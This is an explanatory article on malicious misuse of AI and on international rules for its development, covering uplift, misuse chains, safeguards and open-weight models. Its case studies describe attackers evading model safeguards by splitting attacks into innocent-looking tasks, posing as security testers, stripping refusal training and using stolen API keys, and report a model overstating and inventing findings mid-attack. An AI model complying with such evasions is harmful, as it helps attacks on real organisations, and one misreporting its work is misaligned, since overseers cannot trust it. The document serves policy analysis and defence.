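# Malicious misuse of advanced AI and international baselines for its development and use

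## What misuse and an international baseline mean

Misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) is the deliberate use of an AI system by a person, a group or a government to cause harm or commit a crime. A swindler who uses AI to imitate a daughter's voice and get money from her parents is misusing it, and so is a ministry that runs face recognition on footage of a peaceful march to arrest the marchers. An international baseline is a minimum set of rules for developing and using AI that every participating state applies. Each state may also set stricter rules. The two subjects are linked because the developer of an AI system, the person who misuses it and the victim can easily be in three different countries.

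### The terms

Definitions of misuse differ on whether it includes using a system as its creators intended, which matters for anyone drafting rules. *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) defines misuse as intentionally using a technology in a way its creators did not intend and would find undesirable or harmful. By that definition, a security service that builds its own system to track dissidents is not misusing it, because it is using the system as its creator intended. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) includes every practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. Only this broader definition lets a government count as a malicious actor, meaning whoever intends the harm, when it uses a system as designed. Its drawback is that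 people disagree about when surveillance protects a society and when it oppresses one, and no definition settles that.

Loss of control is a separate danger, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of those responsible for it and they cannot easily stop or correct it.

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model (one that can write, program and analyse, rather than do a single job) that is among the most capable in existence at the time. OpenAI's GPT-5 was one in the autumn of 2025. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines the frontier by ability alone, with no fixed figure for model size or the computing power used in training, so the boundary moves as the technology improves. This is awkward for lawmakers because a model that can help with a serious crime this year can still do so in two years, when better models have come out and it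 is no longer at the frontier. A capability threshold addresses this by setting a level of dangerous ability at which stricter duties begin, and that level does not change when a competitor releases a stronger model.

Most companies keep their best models on their own servers and sell access. The developer of an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek-V3.2 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, publishes its weights, which are the numbers the model learns in training and on which its behaviour depends. Anyone can then download, run and alter the model. Researchers and poorer organisations benefit a good deal from this. But Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, that nobody can recall such a model after its release, that its protections are easier to remove, and that people can run it without the developer monitoring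 its use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the ability. If that estimate is roughly right, a dangerous ability that appears first in a closed model is likely to be available without supervision within about a year.

AI is also a dual-use technology, meaning that the same ability can serve defence and attack. A program that finds flaws in software can help one person repair them and another break in. The term comes from American arms policy of the 1990s, where, according to Boulanin and colleagues, it referred to technologies that had peaceful purposes and also underlay weapons of mass destruction. Writers on AI now use it for almost anything with a good primary purpose and a harmful secondary one. Brundage and colleagues called AI dual-use in the same sense that human intelligence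 is, and noted that a drone delivering parcels may differ little from one delivering explosives. If so, a rule that forbids the ability would also forbid parcel delivery, so a workable rule has to depend on who gets access, under what conditions and for what purpose.

Uplift is the increase in a malicious actor's chance of success, or in the harm done, when the actor has an AI system compared with the tools available without it. An uplift study measures this by giving one group of people a task with the model and another group the same task without it, usually with ordinary internet access. Suppose that 10 of 100 novices complete a laboratory procedure using websites and textbooks, and 25 of 100 complete it when they also have the model. The uplift is 15 percentage points. The same result can sound more alarming when reported as a success rate 2.5 times as high.

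A model's measured effect also depends on what it is compared with. Bengio and colleagues distinguish uplift from marginal risk, the risk a new release adds to that from existing models and other technologies. If last year's model already brought the novices to 23 in 100, the new one adds only 2 points. A developer could therefore truthfully report a small marginal risk at every release while the total uplift, compared with a world without AI, kept growing.

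Safeguards are measures a developer uses to stop or detect harmful use. They include training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests, such as a request to explain how to make nerve gas, as well as filters, account monitoring and identity checks. According to Bengio and colleagues, safeguards have become harder to get around, but users can still sometimes obtain harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. Developers therefore layer several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses.

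### The forecast of 2018

Concern about the malicious use of AI predates today's chatbots. In February 2017, a two-day workshop at the University of Oxford brought together specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. The resulting report by Brundage and colleagues, published a year later, had 26 authors from 14 institutions, according to *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI* (Cussins, 2018). They considered only technology that existed at least as a research demonstration or was plausible within five years. They examined how a person or organisation could deliberately use machine learning to undermine someone else's security, and excluded unemployment, accidents and races between developers that lead them to cut back on safety.

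"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" sorts possible attacks into three domains. Digital security concerns computers and the people who operate them. AI might pick out promising victims, write messages to deceive them or search software for flaws. Physical security concerns attacks with drones, robots and vehicles. Political security concerns surveillance, targeted propaganda and faked recordings, which the report considers most worrying in the hands of authoritarian states but also a threat to public debate in democracies. The domains overlap. In one of the report's scenarios, an attacker uses an advertisement for model trains, tailored to a single employee, to steal her password to a security robot, and the password is then put up for sale.

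The prediction was that AI would make existing attacks cheaper, create new ones and make attackers harder to identify. OpenAI, where three of the authors then worked, summarised it the same way.

The argument about cost is the most carefully developed of the three. An attacker normally has to choose between scale and quality. Ordinary phishing, the mass mailing of fraudulent messages, is cheap but mostly fails. Spear phishing, in which the attacker studies a particular victim and writes to them posing as a friend or colleague, succeeds more often but takes skilled labour. If software can do the research and the writing, attackers largely no longer have to choose. More people can afford spear phishing, those who already use it can use it more often, and it becomes worthwhile against victims who previously weren't worth the effort.

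*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* predicted two sources of new attacks. Attackers could use AI to do things that people cannot, such as imitating a stranger's voice convincingly or steering every drone in a swarm at once. They could also exploit weaknesses in AI systems. For example, changing a few pixels in the image of a stop sign might mislead a driverless car, even though a human driver would notice nothing. The paper also argued that automation helps attackers stay anonymous, because they no longer need to be present or deal with the victim in person. This distance may also make some people more willing to attack. These predictions assumed that defenders would fail to adapt, and the paper left open whether attackers or defenders would gain the advantage in the long run.

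By 2026, the expectation about cost had proved the most accurate. Many tools for making harmful synthetic images, audio and text cost little or nothing and require no technical skill, according to the International AI Safety Report, as quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes a steady spread of AI in cybercrime. The share of malicious emails written by AI had doubled by the second half of 2024, an underground market in AI attack tools emerged in 2025, and malicious software made with generative AI was common by 2026. The paper counts any use of AI in support of an attack, so its findings are evidence of adoption but don't measure how much more damage resulted. Most of this spread also came after the five-year period covered by the 2018 forecast.

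The evidence for new kinds of misuse is more mixed. Convincing voice imitation did arrive, but most of what malicious actors have been doing with AI looks like older crime done faster. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026), which draws on reports by OpenAI and the British cyber authorities among others, describes attackers who mostly use their existing methods more quickly. Because the paper dates from May 2026 and summarises observed behaviour, it cannot rule out that newer models allow more. In the physical domain, Boulanin and colleagues' real example is the commercial drone with automatic navigation and tracking, which armed forces have used on a massive scale against its manufacturer's stated wishes. Armed groups were already flying cheap drones loaded with explosives when the 2018 report came out, so this looks more like the spread of an existing practice than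 a new one.

The claim about identification is the hardest to judge. Anyone can use many of the tools anonymously, as the passage quoted by ASIS International also notes, but attackers who do so may still be identified. Using a model on a company's servers may even leave more of a trail than older methods did, because the company can keep account records. Open-weight models leave no such record, and Bengio and colleagues judge misuse of them harder to trace. The claim therefore seems right for open-weight models, but I know of no count of unsolved attacks that would settle it for the rest.

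The categories of misuse have also changed since 2018. Bengio and colleagues divide malicious use into criminal activity with AI-generated content, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks. Biological and chemical weapons, which were absent from the 2018 summary of the three domains, now have their own section. Drones and robots have no separate heading, partly because the assessment covers only general-purpose AI.

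### What kind of rule a baseline is

One possible rule would require developers to submit any model above a certain capability threshold to independent evaluation before release, meaning testing by qualified people who do not work for the developer. If a company announces that it will do this, it has made a voluntary pledge, which it can later abandon. If engineers and testers agree on how to run the evaluation and record the results, they have written a technical standard, which describes how to do the evaluation well but does not itself require anyone to do it. The rule becomes part of a baseline when a group of states each commit to requiring it of developers under their jurisdiction.

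A full treaty regime goes further by adding ratification, usually a permanent organisation, and often inspections and a dispute procedure, as with the Chemical Weapons Convention and its inspectorate in The Hague. "Baseline" describes how much the states have in common, whatever legal form they use to bind themselves. A treaty can contain a baseline, but states could also put one into effect through matching national laws.

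Bengio and colleagues found that AI risk management is still largely voluntary, though a few jurisdictions are beginning to turn parts of it into law. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frameworks describing how they would manage the risks of more capable models. Boulanin and colleagues doubt that voluntary measures can be enough. After consulting more than 200 experts, they describe uneven practice among the large companies and report that smaller firms rarely treated dual-use concerns as a top priority. They call this a collective action problem because taking precautions puts a developer at a disadvantage to competitors that don't, and they argue that governments have to coordinate to make minimum standards apply to everyone.

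A serious argument for waiting is that early rules may entrench measures that do not work. But late rules leave people exposed in the meantime, and Bengio and colleagues call this tradeoff an "evidence dilemma". A rule that many governments have to agree on is presumably harder to correct than a national one, which increases the risk of entrenching a bad measure. This risk does not rule out a baseline, but it does suggest limiting the agreed text to duties that are likely to last, such as the duty to have a model tested, and leaving the testing methods to standards that specialists can revise every year.

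### Why national rules may fall short

A gang in one country might use a model made in a second country to defraud pensioners in a third. The victims' country has the strongest reason to act, but it may have no power to inspect the model or to order the developer to close the gang's accounts. The gang's country can arrest the gang if it has a suitable law, investigators who understand the evidence, and the will to act on behalf of foreigners. The developer's country can impose safeguards on the developer, but it would do so at some cost to its own industry and largely for the benefit of people who live elsewhere.

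This is close to the actual distribution of power over AI. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) finds that companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. The United States has an estimated 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15 per cent. Most states depend on systems they can neither build nor inspect, and many rich countries also lack the expertise to assess a frontier model. Incident reporting is often unreliable too. The World Internet Conference reviewed public information on 24 countries up to the end of August 2026 and found that fewer than 30 per cent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. The review warns against reading the sample as a ranking, and published arrangements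 may work better or worse in practice than they look on paper.

The same concentration may make a worldwide agreement unnecessary for governing the development of frontier models. If two countries produce nearly all the leading models, their national rules would reach nearly all the leading developers, and a large market can impose conditions on foreign companies that want to sell there. A useful baseline could therefore start with few members. But this depends on both countries having adequate rules at the same time, and each has reason to fear that its own strictness will help the other. It would also do little about open-weight models already in circulation, or about a perpetrator in a country that does not prosecute.

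Rules on development and rules on use therefore serve different purposes. Rules on development require a model's maker to, for instance, test it for dangerous abilities, fit safeguards or protect the weights from theft. They can take effect before anyone is hurt, and they need the agreement of the few states where the makers are based. Rules on use prohibit anyone, including officials, from using an AI system in certain ways, whoever made it. States mostly enforce these rules after an offence or an attempt, and because an offender can work from almost anywhere, they are more useful the more states apply them.

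Some parties are both developers and users. A hobbyist who downloads an open-weight model, trains the refusals out of it and passes it on is a developer of sorts, and a government that builds a surveillance system for its own police fills both roles. The World Internet Conference proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's actual control over models, interfaces, permissions and applications. The original developer would then be responsible for the safeguards at release, and the hobbyist for removing them.

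## The steps from a harmful intention to harm

A model that could help with a crime causes harm only if someone uses it to commit one. That person has to want to cause harm, get access to a capable model, get useful help from it, carry out the act and cause damage. An attempt can fail at any of these steps, and AI helps much more with some of them than with others.

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, call this kind of sequence the Misuse Chain and sort countermeasures by where they interrupt it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) starts the sequence earlier, when an ability is developed and spreads to users, and separates the first harmful event from its wider effects.

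### What AI changes at each step

Suppose a dismissed employee wants to wreck his former company's computers. AI may affect whether he acts on his grudge. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes would-be offenders partly by how much time each is willing to spend. If the necessary skills take six months to learn and the employee's anger lasts six weeks, he will give up, but he may finish if a model cuts the learning time to a month. The number of serious attempts can therefore rise without anyone becoming more malicious. Attempts end at this stage when people calm down or fear prison, and Anderljung and Hazell note that the law often punishes an attempt even if it harms nobody.

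He then needs access to a model that is good enough. He may need only a browser and a bank card to get it, but he can fail if the models available to him are too weak or a developer closes his account.

A model's help is useful to someone planning harm only if it is correct, they can apply it, and it adds to what they could have found elsewhere. Unlike a textbook, a model can fit its explanation to their situation and correct their mistakes. But it may refuse or give a wrong answer, and a novice may lose weeks to an error that an expert would probably notice.

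Carrying out the act usually takes things that a model can't supply. A former employee may need a password that the company cancelled on the day he left. Anderljung and Hazell point out that a poisoner needs ingredients as well as a design, and that a propagandist needs social media accounts that look authentic. This obstacle is shrinking for acts that take place entirely on computers, because AI agents (systems that can run programs and operate websites as well as write text) can do part of the work. They are much less help to someone who has to buy chemicals and handle them safely.

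The damage then depends heavily on the victim. Good backups might make the difference between a company losing an afternoon and closing. AI can also increase the damage by letting one attacker target fifty companies instead of one. How people respond to an attempt affects the next one. Anderljung and Hazell recount that in 2019 a Harvard student used GPT-2, an early language model, to submit 1,001 comments to a public consultation in Idaho. Officials took the comments seriously until the student told them what he had done. Partly in response, the US government's website for public comments added tests to tell people from programs.

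### The routes to a capable model

Harm from misuse occurs after a model's release, but a developer can act against it before and after release. Kangeter (2024), in *A Lifecycle Approach to AI Risk Reduction*, calls measures during development and training "upstream" and later ones "downstream". The number of downstream measures still available depends on how the malicious actor got the model.

A hosted service leaves the developer with the most control. The model runs on computers that the developer owns or rents, so every request and answer passes through them. The developer can scan the traffic, block an answer, close an account, fix a weakness and, as a last resort, withdraw the model. The developer may see less when another company builds a product on the model, since many people's requests can then arrive under one account. Anderljung and Hazell point out that the developer often can't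 tell whether a question about hacking a network comes from a criminal or a security professional.

A developer loses most of that control when it publishes a model's weights. Monitoring, filters and bans all depend on controlling access, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Refusal training remains in the published weights, but anyone who has them can often reverse it easily. Until publication, the developer can still test and change the model, leave dangerous material out of its training data or decide not to publish. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

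Someone who steals the weights of a closed model gains much the same freedom. The developer can guard the files, limit which employees can reach them and watch for unusually large transfers, but it can't switch off a stolen copy. The thief still needs powerful computers to run a large model, and may prefer to keep it secret. A theft could therefore give only one group access to the model, although that group might be a foreign intelligence service.

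An insider may not need to steal anything to misuse a model. The method of Clymer and colleagues starts with a version of the model that its developer has trained to answer every request, so that evaluators can see what it can do. An employee with permission to use such a version would meet no refusals. The developer can still see much of what its staff do with the model if it records their use as carefully as its customers', and it can require two people to approve sensitive work. But a senior insider may know what the records contain or have the authority to change them.

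Finally, an actor with enough money can train its own model. The malicious actor is then also the developer, so outsiders can intervene only through what it has to buy or rent. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that cloud companies and sellers of specialised chips could check their customers for likely misuse. Copying an existing model is cheaper. In a method called distillation, a developer trains a new model on the existing model's answers. The owner of the original may notice the large number of requests and close the accounts, but it cannot control the finished copy.

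A model distilled from another may also be less capable than the original. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks. The Decoder raised distillation as a possible explanation.

### How the safeguards work

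In refusal training, which takes place before release, the developer gives the model examples of harmful requests and rewards it for declining them, often according to a written set of principles. This gives the model a strong tendency to refuse requests it identifies as harmful, but does not guarantee refusal.

Filters are separate programs, often smaller AI models, that check requests to the main model and its answers. An input filter checks each request before it reaches the main model. An output filter checks the request and the answer together, which helps because a harmless-looking request can produce a dangerous answer. In the design Clymer and colleagues describe, both filters block harmful material immediately and record the incident.

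Account monitoring looks for patterns across many exchanges. One question about the locks on a certain building may mean little, but forty in a week are more suspicious. Under the same design, repeated suspicious requests lead to a temporary suspension, then a warning, then a ban. In the worst cases, an employee reviews the record and reports the user to the authorities.

A ban achieves little if the user can quickly open a new account, so the developer may also check identities. Identity checks make staged access possible, where the public gets a version that declines the most dangerous work and vetted users get fuller access. A hospital's security team might qualify, as might the researchers Anderljung and Hazell describe, who need information about poisons to develop countermeasures.

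Users have repeatedly got around such safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that safeguards on models with advanced biological and chemical abilities can fail consistently.

An imperfect safeguard can still work if evading it takes long enough. Clymer and colleagues propose a way to measure that time. Experts would write a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer would pay testers to get the model to answer them. The developer would record how long the testers need, add the time a real offender would lose to bans, and compare the total with the time the model would save the offender. If the model saves a novice ten weeks but evading the safeguards takes twelve, the novice would finish sooner without the model.

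Testing has to continue after release because someone may discover and publish a trick that defeats all the safeguards at once. Clymer and colleagues simulate a case in which risk takes three months to exceed the developer's limit after such a discovery, so a developer that responds within one month stays below it. They chose the numbers to illustrate their method, and they acknowledge that the method suits crimes requiring days or weeks of help but is hard to apply where a few answers are enough.

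Stricter filters also stop more legitimate users. Suppose a service receives a million requests, 100 of them malicious, and its filter catches 90% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others. It stops 90 malicious requests and 9,999 legitimate ones. Anderljung and Hazell call this problem the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, and compare the harm that a measure prevents with the benefit that it destroys. By that test, the filter is worthwhile only if the average malicious request does more than 111 times as much harm as the average legitimate request does good. A filter that blocks help with biological weapons would easily pass, but one that blocks help with persuasive emails might not, especially since a fraudulent message can look just like ordinary marketing.

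### A simple model of misuse

A short formula shows how these steps combine:

**Expected successes = people with the motive × share who try × chance of success**

The figures in the table are invented for illustration. They start with 1,000 people who have the motive.

| Situation | Calculation | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 1,000 × 10% × 1% | 1 |
| AI help for everyone | 1,000 × 20% × 3% | 6 |
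| Safeguards deny help to 90% | (900 × 10% × 1%) + (100 × 20% × 3%) | 1.5 |

AI doubles the share of people who try and triples their chance of success, so the expected number of successes rises sixfold. The safeguards remove most of the increase. The 100 people who still get help are a tenth of the group but account for 0.6 of the remaining 1.5 expected successes.

The last row assumes that people who are denied help behave as if the model did not exist. But they might hear about the model, decide to try, and discover too late that it won't help them. If 20% of the 900 still try, with the old 1% chance of success, they add 1.8 successes and the total becomes 2.4. Safeguards therefore work better if people expect them to work.

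There is some evidence that AI can affect both how many people try to cause harm and how often they succeed. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) modelled nine kinds of computer attack using four factors: the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per success. The estimates came partly from cybersecurity experts and partly from language models standing in for experts. In seven of the nine cases, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI then available than with little or no AI. All four factors contributed to the increase, and none dominated.

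These results are tentative, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. Human experts assessed only one case, and they disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. The share who try in the formula above is therefore probably harder to estimate than the chance of success.

An attack's chance of success also depends on several stages. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) calculates it by multiplying the chance of passing each stage, given success in the earlier ones. In another invented example, an attack with five stages and a 50% chance at each succeeds about 3% of the time. If AI makes one stage certain, the figure doubles to about 6%. If AI raises every stage to 70%, it reaches about 17%. But if one stage has a 1% chance and AI doesn't help with it, the whole attack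 can't succeed more than 1% of the time, however much AI helps with the rest. This is a good reason to protect stages outside the AI model, for example by checking who buys dangerous materials.

The formula treats every success as equal, so a stolen password counts as much as a poisoned water supply. Anterola and colleagues multiply by the damage per success to get expected harm. They also adjust for how a developer releases the model, with a value of 1 for a public hosted service, less than 1 for restricted access, and a value that can exceed 1 for open weights. These values are their own assumptions and have the weakest evidence in their cyber model.

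The formula also leaves out defenders' use of AI. A company might use the same model to find and fix a flaw before the dismissed employee discovers it. If defenders halved the 3% chance of success, the six successes in the second row would fall to three. Better backups would instead reduce the damage from each success. The formula can therefore overstate the value of a safeguard that also keeps defenders from using the model.

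It also counts each person once and assumes that attempts are independent, although one success may teach or inspire others. It does not suit a government that uses its own system to watch millions of people every day, because counting separate attempts would make little sense in that case.

### Open weights and the time that safeguards buy

Safeguards on a hosted model matter less once an equally capable open-weight model is available. Estimates of how long open-weight models take to catch up depend on what researchers measure. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into an index of ability. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points on the index, similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

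In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, based on two open-weight models and cyber tasks only. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, performed about as well on short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model that the American company Anthropic had released in February. On longer simulated attacks, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November. The other open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, was five months behind on the short tasks and did worse than GLM-5.2 on the long ones. AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. It didn't tune the open-weight models for its tests, so it may slightly underestimate them, and it warns against applying the result to other abilities.

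Other measurements fall in a similar range. CAISI found GLM-5.2 comparable to a closed model released four months earlier on cyber tasks, and to one released six months earlier overall. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch's cyber index. The October figure doesn't show that the gap has widened since July, because AISI and Epoch used different tests. AISI notes that in April 2026 two closed models made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen, and that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will match them as quickly as they matched earlier ones.

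On these estimates, safeguards on a hosted model reduce misuse for perhaps four to seven months. The invented figures in the table can illustrate the effect if they are treated as yearly rates. If an equally capable open-weight model appears after four months, and everyone with the motive can use it, the expected total for the year is 4.5 successes, compared with 6 without safeguards. If it appears after seven months, the total is about 3.4. In both cases, most of the expected successes come after the open-weight model appears.

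AISI calls the time before open-weight models catch up with the best closed models "preparation time", in which defenders with access to the closed models can find and repair weaknesses before others can exploit them without supervision. Staged access could lengthen this period by giving defenders a model before the public. But a hospital that takes a year to replace its old software gains little from a five-month head start. The largest open-weight models still need expensive computers, which gives slow organisations somewhat more time, though this may not last long either. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics processors matched the frontier's performance within a year or less.

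Developers may still have good reasons to publish weights. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patients' records to another company. It can adapt the model to its needs, and the developer can't change or withdraw the hospital's copy without warning. Open-weight models can also be much cheaper. AISI calculated that one long test cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Lower prices help poorer organisations a lot, but they also make repeated attacks cheaper.

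Some safety research requires access to a model's weights, and AISI uses open-weight models for part of its own research. Anderljung and Hazell add that restricting academics' access to the most capable models would make it harder for society to understand those models' limits and effects. Open weights also reduce dependence on a few companies and governments, which could misuse their control of the strongest models.

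Defenders benefit too. Hugging Face, which hosts models for download, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when AI agents from OpenAI broke into its systems in July 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can prevent millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety organisation, considers this overstated. He points out in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way criminals can.

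The Hugging Face case shows that an open-weight model can help a technically skilled defender, but we can't infer from it how a small clinic would fare. Delangue's company also depends on open models, which is a reason to look for evidence from elsewhere. The balance between attackers and defenders probably differs between abilities. Developers can often fix a software flaw once someone finds it, so giving defenders the same tools as attackers may work reasonably well. A vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute than a software update, so the argument is weaker for biological weapons.

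This favours making decisions about particular dangerous abilities instead of treating all open weights alike. Those decisions have to come before publication. The Singapore Consensus describes careful filtering of training data as the safeguard currently hardest to remove from a published model. It also concludes that society can't rely on prevention alone once the weights are public, so it has to become better at withstanding misuse.

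## Computer intrusion and extortion

An intruder first looks for a weak point in a computer network, such as a software flaw or an exposed password. Once inside, the intruder moves from the first machine to more valuable ones and copies or locks their data. A spy then reads the data and keeps quiet, while an extortionist threatens to publish it unless the victim pays.

### What AI does and what people still do

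Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Attackers used Claude models to search for exposed systems, write malicious software, try stolen passwords on one machine after another and sort stolen files. Sorting matters because a thief with a terabyte of unfamiliar documents has little to sell until someone works out which ones are important.

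People mostly decided whom to attack and how to make money, and judged whether the results were any good. Some attackers used the model as a programming assistant, while others left groups of agents running for days. More autonomy didn't necessarily mean more harm, since a person directed every step in several of the most serious cases.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a broader sample, matching a year of such activity to a standard list of attackers' techniques. According to a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), the sample consisted of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned, 67.3% of which used AI for offensive tools such as malware. The sample excludes everyone Anthropic failed to catch, and turning a request for malware into a working attack takes further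 steps.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-known case is described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful break-ins.

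The attackers built their system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The system divided each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to separate copies of the model, so that each job looked legitimate by itself. The operators also claimed to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. This story worked for a while because such firms ask for much the same help. Anthropic eventually detected the group because its activity was so persistent, and spent ten days tracing the activity, closing accounts and warning victims.

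Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and gave approval before the first actual attack, before the use of stolen passwords, and before the final removal of data. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. Measured by time, the model's share of that example could be from 86% to 99%, so the percentage depends heavily on what one counts. The percentage is also a poor measure of who was necessary, because the attack would have stopped without the operator's few minutes of review.

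The model often overstated what it had found and occasionally made things up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as secret discoveries. The operators therefore had to check everything, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Some outside experts doubted the account. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else could. Others complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces, such as network addresses, that outside investigators could use to check the story. Anthropic also did not publish its grounds for blaming China.

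There is also no estimate of how much more the group achieved by using Claude. It relied overwhelmingly on standard, freely available testing tools, some of which already automate the search for weak points, and nobody outside the group knows how many of the 30 organisations it would have broken into without Claude. The case is fairly good evidence that a well-funded group could hand most of its routine work to a model in 2025, but much weaker evidence that the group stole more as a result.

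### Extortion and the newer cases

Criminals were using AI in similar ways at about the same time. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) described a large extortion operation that used Claude Code. It also described a criminal with only basic programming skills who sold ransomware made with AI. Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until they pay.

The 2026 cases are larger. Anthropic linked several groups of accounts to suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands money not to publish it. They took more than a terabyte from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and posted the data on a public website to pressure the company to pay. Another affiliate broke into a software supplier and used that access to extract about 200 customers' data. In about 34 hours, it also copied over 2,100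 sets of login tokens (which let a program into an account without a password) from more than 40 companies' systems. Anthropic reports that AI agents did nearly all of this work. In a separate break-in, the attackers went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

A Russian-speaking criminal, GTG-50020, took about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it, through extortion or sale. The same actor then attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, using small variations on a method that had worked once. The actor was trying to get hold of an unreleased Claude model but failed.

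Several of these attackers stole API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a hosted model, and ran their attacks through the key owners' accounts and at the owners' expense. One stolen key worked for about three weeks. Key theft weakens two of the safeguards that hosted services depend on, because an identity check finds a legitimate customer, and a ban falls on that customer instead of the attacker.

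Several of the attackers Anthropic describes seem to have had real skill and used AI to do the work of a much bigger team. This differs slightly from Anthropic's conclusion that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, which CyberScoop headlined *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. Two undergraduates in China, whose group found more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in a month, were studying computing, and one had already interned at a security company. A lone French-speaking activist, who got inside at least 14 of 42 political and media organisations, wrote his or her own scanning software. ShinyHunters had carried out large thefts before. The ransomware seller of 2025 is closer to a novice whom AI made dangerous.

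All of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which sees only the use of its own models and chose the most notable cases it had found. Microsoft provides some outside support, having described in July 2026 a method of theft that Anthropic later attributed to a Russian espionage group. The attackers used Anthropic's ordinary models, and the company found no malicious cyber activity on Claude Fable or Mythos, its most capable lines. The cases may understate what attackers could do with the best models if they got past the safeguards.

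A more recent attack, on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, is harder to use as evidence. In late November 2026, intruders disabled many of the department's online services. Millions of benefit claimants were still without them on the fifth day, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, a Turkish news report. The press called the attack AI-assisted, but the government had not named the attackers, and the label alone doesn't establish whether AI planned the intrusion or only helped with a minor task such as editing an email.

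### Tests on simulated networks

Case reports show what attackers did with the models they had. To find out what newer models can do, AISI builds cyber ranges, practice networks that a model can attack without harming anyone.

The Last Ones is a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to conquer, from first looking around to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, and averaged 22 steps over its ten attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview and reported those results in May, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

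| Range | Model | Runs in which it finished |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

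The rise from three completions to six is weak evidence that the newer version had improved, because ten attempts is a small sample. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone could produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about a quarter of the time. The newer version's completion of Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment, is better evidence because no model had finished it before.

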